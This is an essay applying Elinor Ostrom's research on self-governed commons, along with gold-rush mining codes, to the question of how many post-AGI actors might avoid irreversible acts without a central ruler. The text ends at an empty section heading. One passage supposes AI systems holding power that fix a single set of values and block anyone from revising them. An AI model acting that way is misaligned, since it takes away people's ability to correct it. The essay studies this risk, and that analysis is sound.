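# Polycentric governance of commons as an alternative to central authority at global scale

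## Commons, polycentric governance and acts that cannot be undone

A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody can easily fence off, such as a pasture, a fishing ground, the water under a valley or the air. Political scientists and economists have studied for decades how users avoid ruining a commons, and many of the groups they studied managed this with no single ruler in charge.

Writers on the long-term future face a version of the same problem. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do about as well as they do it, then states, companies, smaller groups and perhaps some AI systems would command it. Some of these "post-AGI actors" could commit irreversible acts, meaning acts whose main effects no later effort can undo. The problem is whether many powerful actors can hold back from such acts without a ruler above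 them all.

A common initial view is that governing a commons requires a central authority, a single body that can make rules for all actors and enforce them. The best-known argument for this view is about grazing animals.

### Hardin's pasture

Economists call something a common-pool resource when it is hard to keep people from using it and one person's use leaves less for others. An unfenced pasture is an example, because anyone can graze animals there and each animal leaves less grass for the rest. Bread is not, because a baker can easily refuse to hand it over. National defence is not either, because protecting one resident leaves no less protection for the others.

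In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all, where each herder decides alone whether to add another animal. The herder keeps the whole gain from the animal, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra animal brings its owner 1 unit of income but does 5 units of damage to the pasture. The owner bears a tenth of the damage, 0.5, and so gains 0.5 overall, while the village as a whole loses 4. Every herder has the same incentive, so they all add animals until the grass is gone. A herder who holds back out of conscience gives up 0.5 without saving the pasture. This problem arises whenever an extra animal does more damage than its owner gains, but less than that gain multiplied by the number of herders, a range that widens as the group grows.

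Readers drew two remedies from this, both of which Hardin offered. The village can turn the pasture into private property, so that whoever overgrazes a plot bears the whole loss, or the state can keep it public and ration its use. Hardin noticed that private property works badly for pollution. A factory owner whose land runs to the middle of a stream has trouble seeing why he has no right to muddy water that flows to people downstream, and nobody can fence the atmosphere. For such problems Hardin proposed "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", modeled on the law against bank robbery.

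That phrase leaves open who does the coercing. Many who took up the argument assumed that it had to be a government.

### Users who made their own rules

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying cases that did not fit Hardin's model. In her early research, she followed private and public water producers on the California coast who were pumping a groundwater basin faster than it refilled, while seawater seeped in. They met monthly in an association, faced each other in court, and eventually went to the legislature and the voters to get a special district for replenishing the basin. Real users can often talk to each other and change the rules, which Hardin's herders cannot do. His pasture also belongs to no one, whereas many real commons belong to a group that excludes outsiders.

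The record is mixed, but much better than Hardin's argument implies. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Ostrom (2010) reviewed it with climate change in mind and found many instances of free riding, but also a surprising number of small and medium-sized groups that cooperate. She argued that people are willing to make sacrifices when they know who else is involved and trust that most of the others are complying.

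She had first hoped to find particular rules that successful groups shared. She gave up, because the rules varied too much from place to place. What the long-lived institutions did share, and the failures lacked, was a set of more general features, which she called design principles. There are eight in the list that *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* takes from her 1990 book:

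1. **Clear boundaries:** everyone can tell where the resource ends and who has the right to use it.
2. **Proportion:** what a user may take fits local conditions and what that user puts in as labour, materials or money.
3. **Collective choice:** most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. **Monitoring:** those who check the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
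5. **Graduated sanctions:** rule-breakers face penalties that depend on how serious the offence was and on its context.
6. **Conflict resolution:** users and officials have quick, cheap, local places to settle disputes.
7. **Right to organise:** outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules, and users hold long-term rights to the resource.
8. **Nested enterprises:** where the resource is part of a larger system, bodies at several levels share the work of governing it.

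Researchers have since tested the list on many other commons, with mostly favourable results. The list includes plenty of coercion. A village that fines a herder for grazing too many sheep is using the coercion Hardin recommended, but imposing it on itself.

The right to organise is harder to apply to post-AGI actors because it concerns a government that is outside the group and leaves it alone. The Californian water producers had such a government, and they made heavy use of its courts and legislature. The most powerful post-AGI actors would have no government above them, and some of them would be governments themselves. Perhaps the nearest equivalent would be great powers that refrain from overriding agreements among smaller ones, but that is a much weaker assurance than a functioning court.

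### What "polycentric" means

The term "polycentric" comes from a dispute about American cities. Reformers in the 1950s saw a "crazy-quilt pattern" of overlapping local governments in metropolitan areas and wanted to merge them into larger units. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), whose first author was Elinor Ostrom's husband and long-time collaborator Vincent, nicknamed the reformers' ideal of one dominant centre "Gargantua". They contrasted it with a polycentric arrangement, which has "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". These centres form a system to the extent that they take each other into account by competing, signing contracts, cooperating, or bringing their conflicts to a central mechanism. Whether they do so in a given place is an empirical question. A decade later, Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* restated the definition in the form most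 useful here: a polycentric system is an order with many decision centres that are formally independent but take each other into account.

Polycentric governance differs from decentralisation, though people often treat the terms as synonyms. In a decentralised system, a centre has handed out some of its authority and could presumably take it back, while in a polycentric one the authority never came from a centre (Allen, 2013). A company's regional offices are decentralised. Sovereign states that trade and make treaties with each other are closer to polycentric, and rival developers of advanced AI in different countries probably would be too.

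A polycentric system can include central institutions. The 1961 definition allows for central mechanisms to resolve conflicts, and Elinor Ostrom's later account includes families, firms, national governments and international regimes, each making rules within its own domain. She thought larger units help to deal with free riders and local tyrants. She called global efforts on climate change "a necessary part of the long-term solution" and had no doubt that the world needed an international treaty, but she objected to waiting for one while doing nothing else. She never claimed that local bodies are enough, so showing that they are not does not refute her position.

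Some of the early evidence for polycentric systems came from policing. Ostrom and her colleagues compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods, and never found a large one that outperformed the smaller ones in the same metropolitan area on direct services to citizens. This is good evidence against merging local departments into a single metropolitan force, but weak evidence about restraining great powers, because every department worked under state law, and one that handled a burglary badly could do better the next time.

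### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton is at the opposite end from Ostrom's overlapping bodies. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

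A world dictatorship would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, and so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A singleton could also arise if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same values, or if a moral code spread because its followers favoured one another and everyone else benefited from joining. It could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Bostrom thinks some of these problems may be unsolvable without one, but he also warns that a whole civilisation goes bad if its singleton does.

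This makes the choice between a singleton and a polycentric system less clear-cut. Without a central authority, many independent powers could police each other so reliably that none could get away with a forbidden act. Bostrom's definition would probably count them as a singleton if their joint policing extended to taxes and territory, but not if it only blocked a short list of acts and left the rest of world politics alone. The second arrangement is more interesting to anyone who fears concentrated power, because preventing a few irreversible acts might require much less than control over everything.

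### The long reflection

One reason to want such restraint to last comes from the philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord, who have proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what to value. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes a passage from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) in which he pictures humanity safe at last, with time to consider the futures open to it and ask which would best realise its potential. The post *what is existential security* lists the three phases of Ord's plan. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and finally sets about achieving its potential.

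*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill gives his reasons. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he believed that slavery was justified. People today are probably making mistakes of similar size without seeing them. A civilisation that spreads to the stars before it finds its mistakes will take them along. MacAskill suggested that ten billion people debate for 10,000 years, and in another conversation he suggested a million years. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is only one hundred-thousandth of that time.

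He said much less about who would keep order in the meantime, and he admitted that somebody still had to work out the structure. He raised the idea of dividing the universe into ten billion shares, one for each person, and letting people trade, but added that there were questions about whether anyone could enforce this. Enforcement matters a great deal because if even one powerful actor does not hold back, the reflection may not happen at all.

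The entry *Long reflection* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, records another objection to the plan, that it makes little sense to split humanity's future into two distinct stages and give one of them precedence. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* objects that MacAskill accepts that people may have enhanced their own minds before the reflection begins, when whether to do so is surely among the main things the reflection would have to decide. If Stocker is right, the actors cannot simply forbid every irreversible act, because some may be part of preparing for the reflection. They would have to agree on which ones are.

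### Three irreversible acts

The clearest example of an act that cannot be undone is the release of a pathogen that spreads from person to person. Whoever releases it cannot recall it, because each infected person can infect others. Vaccination eventually eradicated smallpox, so even a widespread disease can be ended, but the deaths it causes are permanent. If a pathogen killed enough people to end civilisation, nobody would be left to run a vaccination campaign.

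Another act that cannot be undone is the launch of self-replicating space probes, which travel to another star, build copies of themselves from the material there, and send the copies onward. In research priorities quoted by MichaelA, philosophers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute give spreading to the stars as their example of an irreversible decision of immense importance. Suppose a probe leaves at nine tenths of the speed of light and its owners change their minds ten years later, when it is nine light-years away. A radio signal gains on it by only a tenth of a light-year per year, so the recall order takes ninety years to arrive. Even then, the order works only if the builders made the probe obey such orders and nobody has tampered with it since. A pursuing craft would be slower than the signal. Bostrom adds a political reason why such a decision is hard to reverse. Once independent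 colonies exist within reach of Earth, even a government of the whole Earth no longer counts as a singleton, because it is no longer the highest authority.

In the remaining example, someone fixes one set of values in AI systems that hold power, and those systems then prevent anyone from revising those values. MacAskill discussed a mild-looking version, in which humanity has obedient AI systems running the economy and tells them to find out what is right and do it. He called that reckless, although he has some sympathy for the view that there are moral truths to find. He would rather have the AI systems offer arguments and leave the judgments to people, or have people hand over decisions only gradually. The summary of an interview recorded in February 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, includes the same worry about "baking in errors we can't yet see".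 A single government could fix values in this way quickly, but thousands of firms and agencies could also bring about the same result by each handing a little more authority to similar systems.

Of the three, the probe launch most clearly involves a common-pool resource. The matter and energy around other stars are hard to guard, and whatever one party's probes use up is gone for everyone else. Freedom from engineered plagues is a public good, like peace, since one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. Commons research can still be useful there, because villages and states both have to get someone to monitor and punish violations for everyone's benefit. But its lessons about how much of a resource to take each year don't apply, because the goal is to prevent every plague.

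### Four contrasts

How far Ostrom's findings carry over depends on what kind of problem the actors face. Some resources grow back after use, and others do not. The harm may be summed harm, which arises only from the added acts of many users, as in overfishing, or single-actor harm, which one actor can do alone whatever the others do. A situation may come round again and again, so that people can punish a cheat and mend a bad rule, or it may come once. And the number of actors able to do the harm may be small or large. Here is where a village pasture, the climate and a probe launch fall:

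| | Village pasture | Climate | Probe launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable? | Yes, within a few seasons | Partly, and very slowly | No |
| Summed or single-actor harm? | Summed | Summed | Single-actor at the start |
| Repeated or one-shot? | Repeated every season | Repeated, up to a point | One-shot |
| Few or many actors? | Few: the households of one village | Many: governments, firms, billions of people | Few at first, more if costs fall |

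Some of these entries are debatable. The climate counts as partly renewable because oceans and plants take carbon dioxide out of the air, but a good part of what people emit stays there for centuries. It offers repeated chances because each year brings new emissions and another opportunity to change policy. Those chances help less if the climate has a threshold, a level of use beyond which a resource shifts abruptly to a worse state. On the remaining contrasts, the climate resembles a very large pasture. No household, and hardly any country, ruins it alone, and Ostrom described climate change as the cumulative result of what families, firms and governments do.

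The probe launch starts as a harm caused by a single actor, but it may become a commons problem. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson which predicts that, without a singleton, competing colonists would burn through the resources of space in a race. Each party would launch because the others were launching, which repeats the problem of Hardin's pasture on a much larger scale. One launch is enough to start the race, so institutions designed to share out the stars fairly would come too late if nobody could stop the first launch.

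A probe launch most resembles the village in the number of actors. If only five or ten parties can build a probe, they can know each other, meet regularly and monitor each other, and Ostrom found that trust can grow under those conditions. A small number also helps with climate, where a deal among the major emitters would cover much of the problem.

With summed harm, though, an agreement can still work despite some cheating. If one household in ten puts too many sheep on the grass, the pasture gets somewhat worse and the village has time to respond. When a single actor can do the harm, the outcome depends on the least restrained actor, and small chances add up. If the chance that somebody commits the act is 1 in 10,000 each year, the total chance is about 1 percent over a century and about 63 percent over MacAskill's 10,000 years. Keeping the total below 1 percent over those 10,000 years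 requires a yearly chance under roughly one in a million. If twenty actors could each commit the act independently, each one's yearly chance would have to stay under about one in twenty million.

No village has ever had to be that reliable. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance never changes, which is too pessimistic if institutions improve with practice. Ostrom thought that learning by trial and error was one of the main advantages of polycentric systems. Here the actors could not learn from a completed violation, so they would have to learn from attempts caught in time.

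## What field studies show about self-governed commons

Some commons have kept good order for generations, although none in the field has had to keep violations below one in a million. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes pastures, forests and irrigation systems whose users had governed them for more than a century, and in one case for more than a thousand years, through wars, floods and epidemics. A Swiss village and the irrigators around Valencia show how such institutions work from day to day.

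### Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Families there own their fields and gardens privately but share the forest and the high summer pasture. In 1483 the residents signed articles founding an association to regulate these common lands. An outsider who bought land in the village got no right to the pasture, because only existing rights holders could admit a new member.

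A rule written down in 1517 forbids citizens to send more cows to the alp than they can feed over the winter, so a family cannot buy extra animals in spring and fatten them on everyone's grass. Enforcing the rule takes little extra work. Herders tend all the cows together over the summer, and the village has to count them anyway because it divides the cheese according to how many cows each family sent. A local official fined anyone over the limit and kept half of the fine.

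All citizens vote on the village statutes, and the cattle owners meet every year to choose the officials who run the alp. Owners usually contribute labour or fees in proportion to their herds. The anthropologist Robert Netting, whose fieldwork Ostrom relied on, found that the land had stayed productive for centuries and the villagers had improved the pasture by weeding and manuring it. They had also used private property alongside the commons for at least five hundred years.

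Netting warned against treating Törbel as the model for every Alpine village, but researchers rarely report overgrazing on other Swiss commons either. Where it did happen, the limits were too loose, or several villages shared one alp without rules that bound them all. Post-AGI actors could easily end up like the villages that shared an alp, each governing itself well at home but still helping to ruin what it shares with the others.

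Ostrom also noticed that villages that need unanimity to change their rules have adapted more slowly to rising labour costs than those that don't. States generally insist on something close to unanimity, since a treaty binds only those who sign it.

### Valencia

Water is scarcer around Valencia than grass is in Törbel, and a farmer who steals it at the right moment can save a season's crop. The river Turia supplies eight main canals and about 16,000 hectares of mostly tiny farms. Water rights belong to the land, and larger plots get larger shares. Farmers on each of seven canals elect a chief officer, or syndic, who must farm land on that canal.

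When water is low, which is most of the time, farms receive it in a fixed order. On their turn, farmers may take all the water their crops need, as long as they waste none. Anyone who isn't ready to open the gate when their turn comes waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops that need water most come first.

With this rotation, monitoring takes almost no extra effort. The next farmer in line is already waiting by the canal and has good reason to notice if the neighbour takes water for too long. Paid guards also patrol, the farmers watch the guards, and a syndic who allows unfair distribution can lose the job. On Thursday mornings the syndics sit as a court outside the cathedral. There are no lawyers, the syndic whose canal is in dispute steps aside, and the others decide immediately in front of a crowd.

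Books of fines survive from Castellón, a nearby district with very similar institutions. Officials there imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom used the books to estimate how often people cheated. About 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 in all, and the books record about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8 percent. The guards must have missed some, but even if there were four times as many thefts, farmers passed up about 97 percent of their chances to steal. They did so even though the usual fine was a few pennies, far below what officials could have charged.

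This is a very good record for an irrigation system, but if each theft had been an irreversible act, there would have been 200 disasters a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because Castellón had no need to stop the last few thefts and presumably saw no point in paying for more guards. The Japanese village of Shiwa is a better guide to what people do when they must prevent every violation. During a severe drought there, the temptation to break the dikes was so strong, even for the guards, that all the adult men patrolled together every night until the emergency was over. Villagers can evidently become much more vigilant when they have to, but Shiwa needed all its men to get through one drought, and a long reflection might require that level of vigilance for thousands of years.

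### Why people complied

Fear of punishment cannot explain much of this compliance, since the fines were usually a small fraction of what a user could gain by cheating. Ostrom proposed that users practise conditional cooperation, in which they promise each other to follow the rules, except in dire emergencies, if the others do the same. Each user then complies as long as they are confident that most others do.

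Ostrom borrowed part of the idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who studied taxpayers. Most people pay their taxes fairly willingly if they believe the government keeps its side of the bargain and other people are paying too. They also know that tax dodgers face coercion when caught. On this view, coercion deters people tempted to cheat and reassures everyone else that they aren't suckers.

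Somebody still has to monitor members and punish violations. Enforcers spend time and lose goodwill, while the whole group benefits. Benefiting from enforcement without contributing to it is called second-order free-riding, and many theorists expected it to make any system without an outside enforcer fail. Ostrom replied that well-chosen rules make monitoring easy, as the Valencian rotation does, and that monitors benefit personally. Guards often keep part of the fine, and in some Japanese villages the post carried great prestige. Monitors also learn whether others are following the rules. A farmer who walks the canal and finds nobody cheating knows it is safe to keep obeying them.

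Ostrom never saw a single violation in the field make everybody stop cooperating for good, although formal models of repeated cooperation often assume that it does. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka sneaked into the forest to cut wood illegally. Nearly everyone knew it, and the inspectors kept quiet. The villagers took wood only out of desperation and believed that the hard times would pass, and the forest survived.

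Such forgiveness works because the trees grow back. A probe launch or an engineered plague would do its damage before anyone could respond by withdrawing cooperation. Actors could still agree to hold back only as long as others did, but each would need to know that nobody else was preparing to act, and preparations in a laboratory are harder to monitor than cows on a pasture. If that confidence failed, conditional cooperators might do worse than unconditional ones, because each could decide to act first.

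The theory doesn't assume that people are selfless, which is an important advantage for a world without a ruler, but it does require enforcement. Ostrom found that reputation and shared norms were never enough by themselves, and that every long-lived community she studied put real effort into monitoring and penalties.

### Tests of the design principles

Ostrom called her list of principles speculative when she published it. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) is the best-known test of them. It scored 91 studies published after her book from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical works averaged only 2.33, which means that much of the criticism was theoretical.

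They also drew 77 individual cases from the more detailed studies. They coded a case as a success if its author reported successful long-term environmental management and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown, and left it blank if the outcome was ambiguous. They then recorded whether each principle was present, absent or impossible to judge. Because some principles combine two conditions, they split three of them, which gave eleven tests:

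| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | under 0.0001 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 0.049 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 0.001 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 0.002 |
| Collective choice | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 0.001 |
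| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | under 0.0001 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | under 0.0001 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 0.019 |
| Conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 0.01 |
| Right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 0.032 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 0.065 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong by chance if the condition made no difference. Researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. Accountable monitors have the strongest association with success of any condition on the list. That fits conditional cooperation well, since people can rely on reports of compliance only if they trust whoever makes them.

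Any plan to extend commons governance from villages to the world would depend most on nesting, in which local bodies sit within larger ones, but nesting has the weakest support of all the principles. It was the only one to miss the 5 percent significance level, though its p-value of 0.065 is hardly different from the 0.049 for resource boundaries, and the test had little power because only eleven cases lacked nesting. Ostrom also proposed this principle only for resources that belong to larger systems, so a small self-contained village may do fine without it. Still, 13 of the 20 failures had nested institutions too.

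Federations of local irrigation groups have succeeded in some cases and failed in others. Ostrom described nine irrigation associations in the northern Philippines that jointly maintain a dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. The river destroys the dam every rainy season, in some years three or four times. The heads of the associations sit on a joint board that decides when to rebuild, and each association manages its own finances. In 1980 members owed an average of about 39 days of unpaid and sometimes dangerous work, and turned up for about 94 percent of it. The federation had only 431 shareholders, all of whom could see whether the dam was standing. By contrast, *Las instituciones horizontales de gestión colectiva del riego* (Sanchis Ibor, 2013) traces how an attempt to add a higher tier on the Turia river, a general irrigation syndicate, failed between 1850 and 1883.

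Testing the principles one at a time can also miss how they work together. Ostrom argued that the principles support each other because people commit to rules they helped design, that suit local conditions, and that accountable monitors enforce with graduated penalties. Cox and colleagues tested each principle separately because most of the cases lacked information on some of them. Their results therefore don't show whether a system that follows only some of the principles, as a global one might, would get part of the benefit or none.

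Cox and colleagues did not test large systems either. They thought it plausible that several principles, including fair sharing of costs and ways to settle conflicts, would apply at higher levels, but said they remained uncertain.

### Police departments in 80 metropolitan areas

The main field evidence that many centres can outperform one comes from the American police studies, which Ostrom and her colleagues extended to 80 metropolitan areas. Ostrom later reported that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people, although reformers had expected so many separate departments to waste money by duplicating work. The most efficient departments in areas with many departments also produced more with their resources than the most efficient departments in areas with few.

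Some police services are cheaper to provide on a large scale, so the researchers did not conclude that small departments were always better. A metropolitan area with both large and small departments could have the advantages of each. This arrangement is polycentric in Ostrom's sense, and it did well by the standards she used.

Those standards were services to citizens and output for a given input. The efficiency result also compares the best departments in each kind of area, so it provides little information about the worst. A city can tolerate one bad department among forty if the rest are excellent. But where one actor can do irreversible harm alone, improving the best performers may do nothing to restrain that actor.

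### Objections to the evidence

Ostrom chose her long-lived cases because they had endured, and studying only survivors can mislead. If the villages that ruined their pastures also had clear boundaries and elected guards, those features would not explain why other villages succeeded. She was aware of the problem and devoted a later chapter of the book to failures. Cox and colleagues also coded many failures, including 30 of the 63 cases in their test of user boundaries. Including failures seems to address the problem well as far as the principles are concerned.

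The surviving commons are also a limited guide to global governance because of how they survived. Ostrom thought it almost impossible that these communities had got their rules right on the first try, or even after several. They corrected the rules she admired over centuries, and a valley that got its rules badly wrong did not ruin the others. A global institution meant to prevent irreversible acts would have to start with rules good enough that it could survive their flaws.

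Another weakness is that the original studies used different measures of success. *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), an earlier version of the review covering 112 studies, accepted whatever measure each study used. Success might mean healthy trees in one study and a lack of quarrels in another. A researcher who admires Ostrom may also be quicker to notice her principles in a thriving village than in a failing one. If this bias were large, though, studies that set out to test the principles should be more favourable than studies that never mention them. Cox and colleagues found no such pattern. The 31 studies that never mentioned the principles averaged 3.97, against 3.60 for the other 60, and the difference was not statistically significant.

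Cause and effect are harder to separate. In an analysis of 95 community forests in India that Cox and colleagues cite, Agrawal and Chhatre found that forests with guards were in worse condition than forests without. The villagers seem to have hired guards because their forests were already in poor condition. Elsewhere, the same problem could make the principles look more effective than they are, if prosperous and trusting communities find it easier to hold meetings, pay guards and keep courts open.

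The communities were also small, and their members had a lot in common. Ostrom noted that none of her long-lived cases involved people who differed greatly in wealth, skills, knowledge or ethnicity. Members expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, so a good reputation was worth keeping. Critics such as Singleton and Taylor think that these conditions explain most of the success, and that the design principles are what a "community of mutually vulnerable actors" can achieve. Cox and colleagues accept that the list of principles is incomplete, but don't think this undermines the support they found for the principles on it. The criticism is serious for post-AGI actors, because a state or company whose AI systems could run its economy and defend it might need very little from its neighbours, and so have much less reason to care what they thought of it.

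Valencia's irrigation communities may have been less equal than Ostrom believed. Garrido pointed out that she relied on works that portrayed Spanish irrigation communities as democratic. In *Las huertas valencianas*, Peris-Albentosa (2015) compared her account with research published since the 1980s and upheld its central claim that local users governed their canals well and with great autonomy. But he found that not all the irrigated districts had stable, democratic communities of peasants between the thirteenth and eighteenth centuries. This weakens Valencia as evidence for collective choice, but it also suggests that self-government can survive a fair amount of inequality. That would be encouraging for governance among states of very unequal power, though the weaker ones might not benefit.

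Institutions can also outlast the problem they were built to solve. Swiss farmers now tend to use their common pastures too little. *Measures against the abandonment of common property summer pastures* (Baur and Nax, 2021) found that the herds sent up for the summer in Grindelwald were about 6 percent below what the land could carry. Farmers there owe communal work for every animal they send, which helps to prevent overgrazing but discourages grazing when there is too little of it. An institution meant to last through a long reflection would need a way to detect when one of its restraints had started to do harm.

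Finally, nearly all of these communities had the backing of a state. Ostrom insisted that no outside authority took part in the daily enforcement of the rules, and the record seems to support her. But the Swiss villages belong to cantons and a federation that regard them as legitimate. *Commons and peasant studies*, a chapter on research into the Swiss commons, contrasts the political security of their tenure with conditions in much of the world. In medieval Valencia, according to Peris-Albentosa's summary of the historian Thomas Glick's work, the crown left local bodies to run the canals but mediated in stubborn disputes between communities, and irrigators could appeal to the king's courts.

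Ostrom acknowledged this by including the right to organise among her principles, and recognising a village's rules takes far less power than running the village. But a state that rarely intervenes can still matter a great deal. It may keep a stronger neighbour from taking the pasture, and users may settle their disputes more readily when they know that a court will otherwise do it for them. Irrigators in northern New Mexico still share water under agreements that territorial courts reached more than a century ago. Finding out how much of this order depends on a state would require studying people who made and enforced rules where the state was weak or had not yet arrived.

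## How users without a state made property rules: mining camps and claim clubs

California in 1848 comes close to that situation. On 24 January a carpenter named James Marshall found gold while building a sawmill, nine days before the peace treaty that transferred the territory from Mexico to the United States. In February the American military governor, Colonel Mason, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mines and put nothing in their place. The gold lay on federal land, so every miner was legally a trespasser until Congress opened that land to mining in 1866.

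Mason could hardly have enforced a mining law anyway. His soldiers earned $7 a month and deserted for the diggings in large numbers. *The California Gold Rush* (Umbeck, 1977) quotes him complaining that he had two companies of regulars left and that they were shrinking every day. By the end of 1849 California had about 107,000 people, most of them newcomers, and nearly every miner carried a gun. Yet when Mason toured the mines in July 1848, he reported that crime was very infrequent.

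The property rules of mining camps are hard to reconcile with the view that self-government works only in small, settled communities. The villagers of Törbel expected their grandchildren to graze the same alp, but a miner usually moved on as soon as he found that his claim held little of value.

### From holes to codes

At first, miners had no property rights in the ground. They dug where it was richest, sometimes four or five of them in a circle six feet across. McDowell (2012), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, retells the story of a man who struck gold while digging a hole for his tent pole. About forty miners were soon digging around him, and he had no right to keep anyone out.

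The earliest rule seems to have been that tools left in a hole meant its owner was coming back. McDowell, a legal historian, compares this to leaving a coat on an armchair in a busy café, which holds the seat for a few minutes but not for the afternoon. The first written codes set claims at about the size of such a hole, between 10 by 10 and 15 by 15 feet.

Miners made their codes at meetings, which were usually called after a quarrel. A miner of 1849 described a creek where fifteen or twenty men were working within a week of the first find. Two of them dug towards each other until they disagreed about where one man's ground ended. Friends of the aggrieved man went round the camp, which by then had at least fifty men, and invited everyone to a meeting that evening. The miners elected a chairman, marked out a district about three miles by two, and fixed the size of a claim.

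At Jackass Gulch, the code allowed each person one claim by occupation, no more than 100 feet square. Anyone who bought a claim needed a bill of sale certified by two disinterested people. Owners had to renew the notices on their ground every ten days until there was enough water to wash the dirt. After that, an owner who was absent for five days without a good excuse lost the claim. A jury of five settled disputes.

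Clay and Wright (2012), in *Gold Rush Legacy*, counted the provisions of 52 mining codes written between 1850 and 1852. All limited the size of a claim, 47 limited how many claims a miner could hold, and 42 required him to work his claim. Only 24 had a procedure for disputes, and only one had a procedure for changing the rules. Clay and Wright think the miners wrote these codes as additions to customs everybody already knew.

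The camps also held criminal trials. In Current's *The Author's Corner with Andrea McDowell* (2022), an interview about her book on the camps, McDowell credits the miners' success to their familiarity with parliamentary procedure. They knew how to call a meeting, propose a resolution, vote on it and act on the result. Expulsion was a convenient punishment for people without jails. Under one set of rules for parties travelling to the mines in 1848, the company would immediately expel a member who stole from another and keep the thief's property. But expulsion only works if the offender has somewhere else to go, so a global system could not use it against a great power.

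### Why the rules took this form

The economist Umbeck explained the codes by the rising value of land. Suppose five miners can take $100 of gold a day from a river bar, ten can take $120, and each could earn $12 a day elsewhere. If nobody can keep anyone out, newcomers arrive until there are ten miners making $12 each, no more than they could earn elsewhere. If the first five could exclude the rest, they would take $100 while the other five earned $60 elsewhere, so property rights would raise the ten miners' total by $40, from $120 to $160 a day.

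Agreements take time and effort too, because people have to negotiate them and guard against thieves. Umbeck recognised that this burden rises with the value of the land, since richer ground is more tempting to steal. He had to assume that it rises more slowly than the gains. If so, miners should make agreements once the ground becomes valuable enough, and the timing fits that prediction. He found no agreement from 1848 that gave one person the exclusive right to a plot. Miners had less need for one then, because anyone who felt crowded could still move upstream. Such agreements appeared after the crowds arrived in 1849.

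The assumption is much less safe for post-AGI actors. If the prize were control of a solar system, the temptation to break an agreement might grow faster than anyone's ability to enforce it.

In a later book, Umbeck also tried to explain how much land each miner got. A miner could spend an hour digging or fighting for more ground, and he would stop enlarging his claim when the extra ground was no longer worth the lost digging. Rational miners who could foresee the resulting claim size would write it into the code without fighting. The same reasoning could also explain majority voting. If miners are about equally good with guns, the larger side would win a fight, so a vote gives the same result. On one river bar, the first arrivals had taken generous claims before a much larger crowd came. The crowd called a meeting and voted to cut claims to forty feet, and the owners had to accept it.

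Zerbe and Anderson (2001) argued in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions* that Umbeck had left out culture. Strangers who need a rule can choose among many workable ones, and they settle more easily on one that already seems natural to all of them. For the Americans in the camps, the rules that seemed natural were based on equality, respect for property, and reward in proportion to work. The main evidence comes from the miners' own writings, in which they praised the claims system for giving everyone an equal chance and keeping a few capitalists from taking over the diggings, and hardly mentioned a balance of force. Zerbe and Anderson also pointed out that Americans almost never fought each other over claims.

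The lack of fighting is consistent with Umbeck's theory, because miners who know how a fight would end have no reason to start one, but people who think a rule is fair also keep the peace. McDowell's objection is better: a gunfight can kill a man, and that loss can't be measured in hours of digging.

She also doubts that American values explain the claims system. Americans also thought property law back east was fair, yet it let owners buy as much land as they liked and leave it idle. At a workshop in Halle in 2003, scholars of recent gold rushes elsewhere described systems much like California's. In Brazil in the 1980s, as in other modern rushes, miners who had never heard of the forty-niners held claims by getting there first and working the ground, and largely ignored the state. McDowell concludes that the geology must be responsible. Gold near the surface attracts more people than anyone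 can keep out, and such a crowd can agree on temporary rights of use.

This is the most persuasive evidence in the debate, because the claims system stays much the same across different cultures. Culture still explains some differences in how miners governed themselves. Written codes, elected chairmen and miner-run criminal courts were distinctively Californian, while in many other rushes a chief, a boss or a committee of elders made the decisions.

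### Rules for taking over a claim

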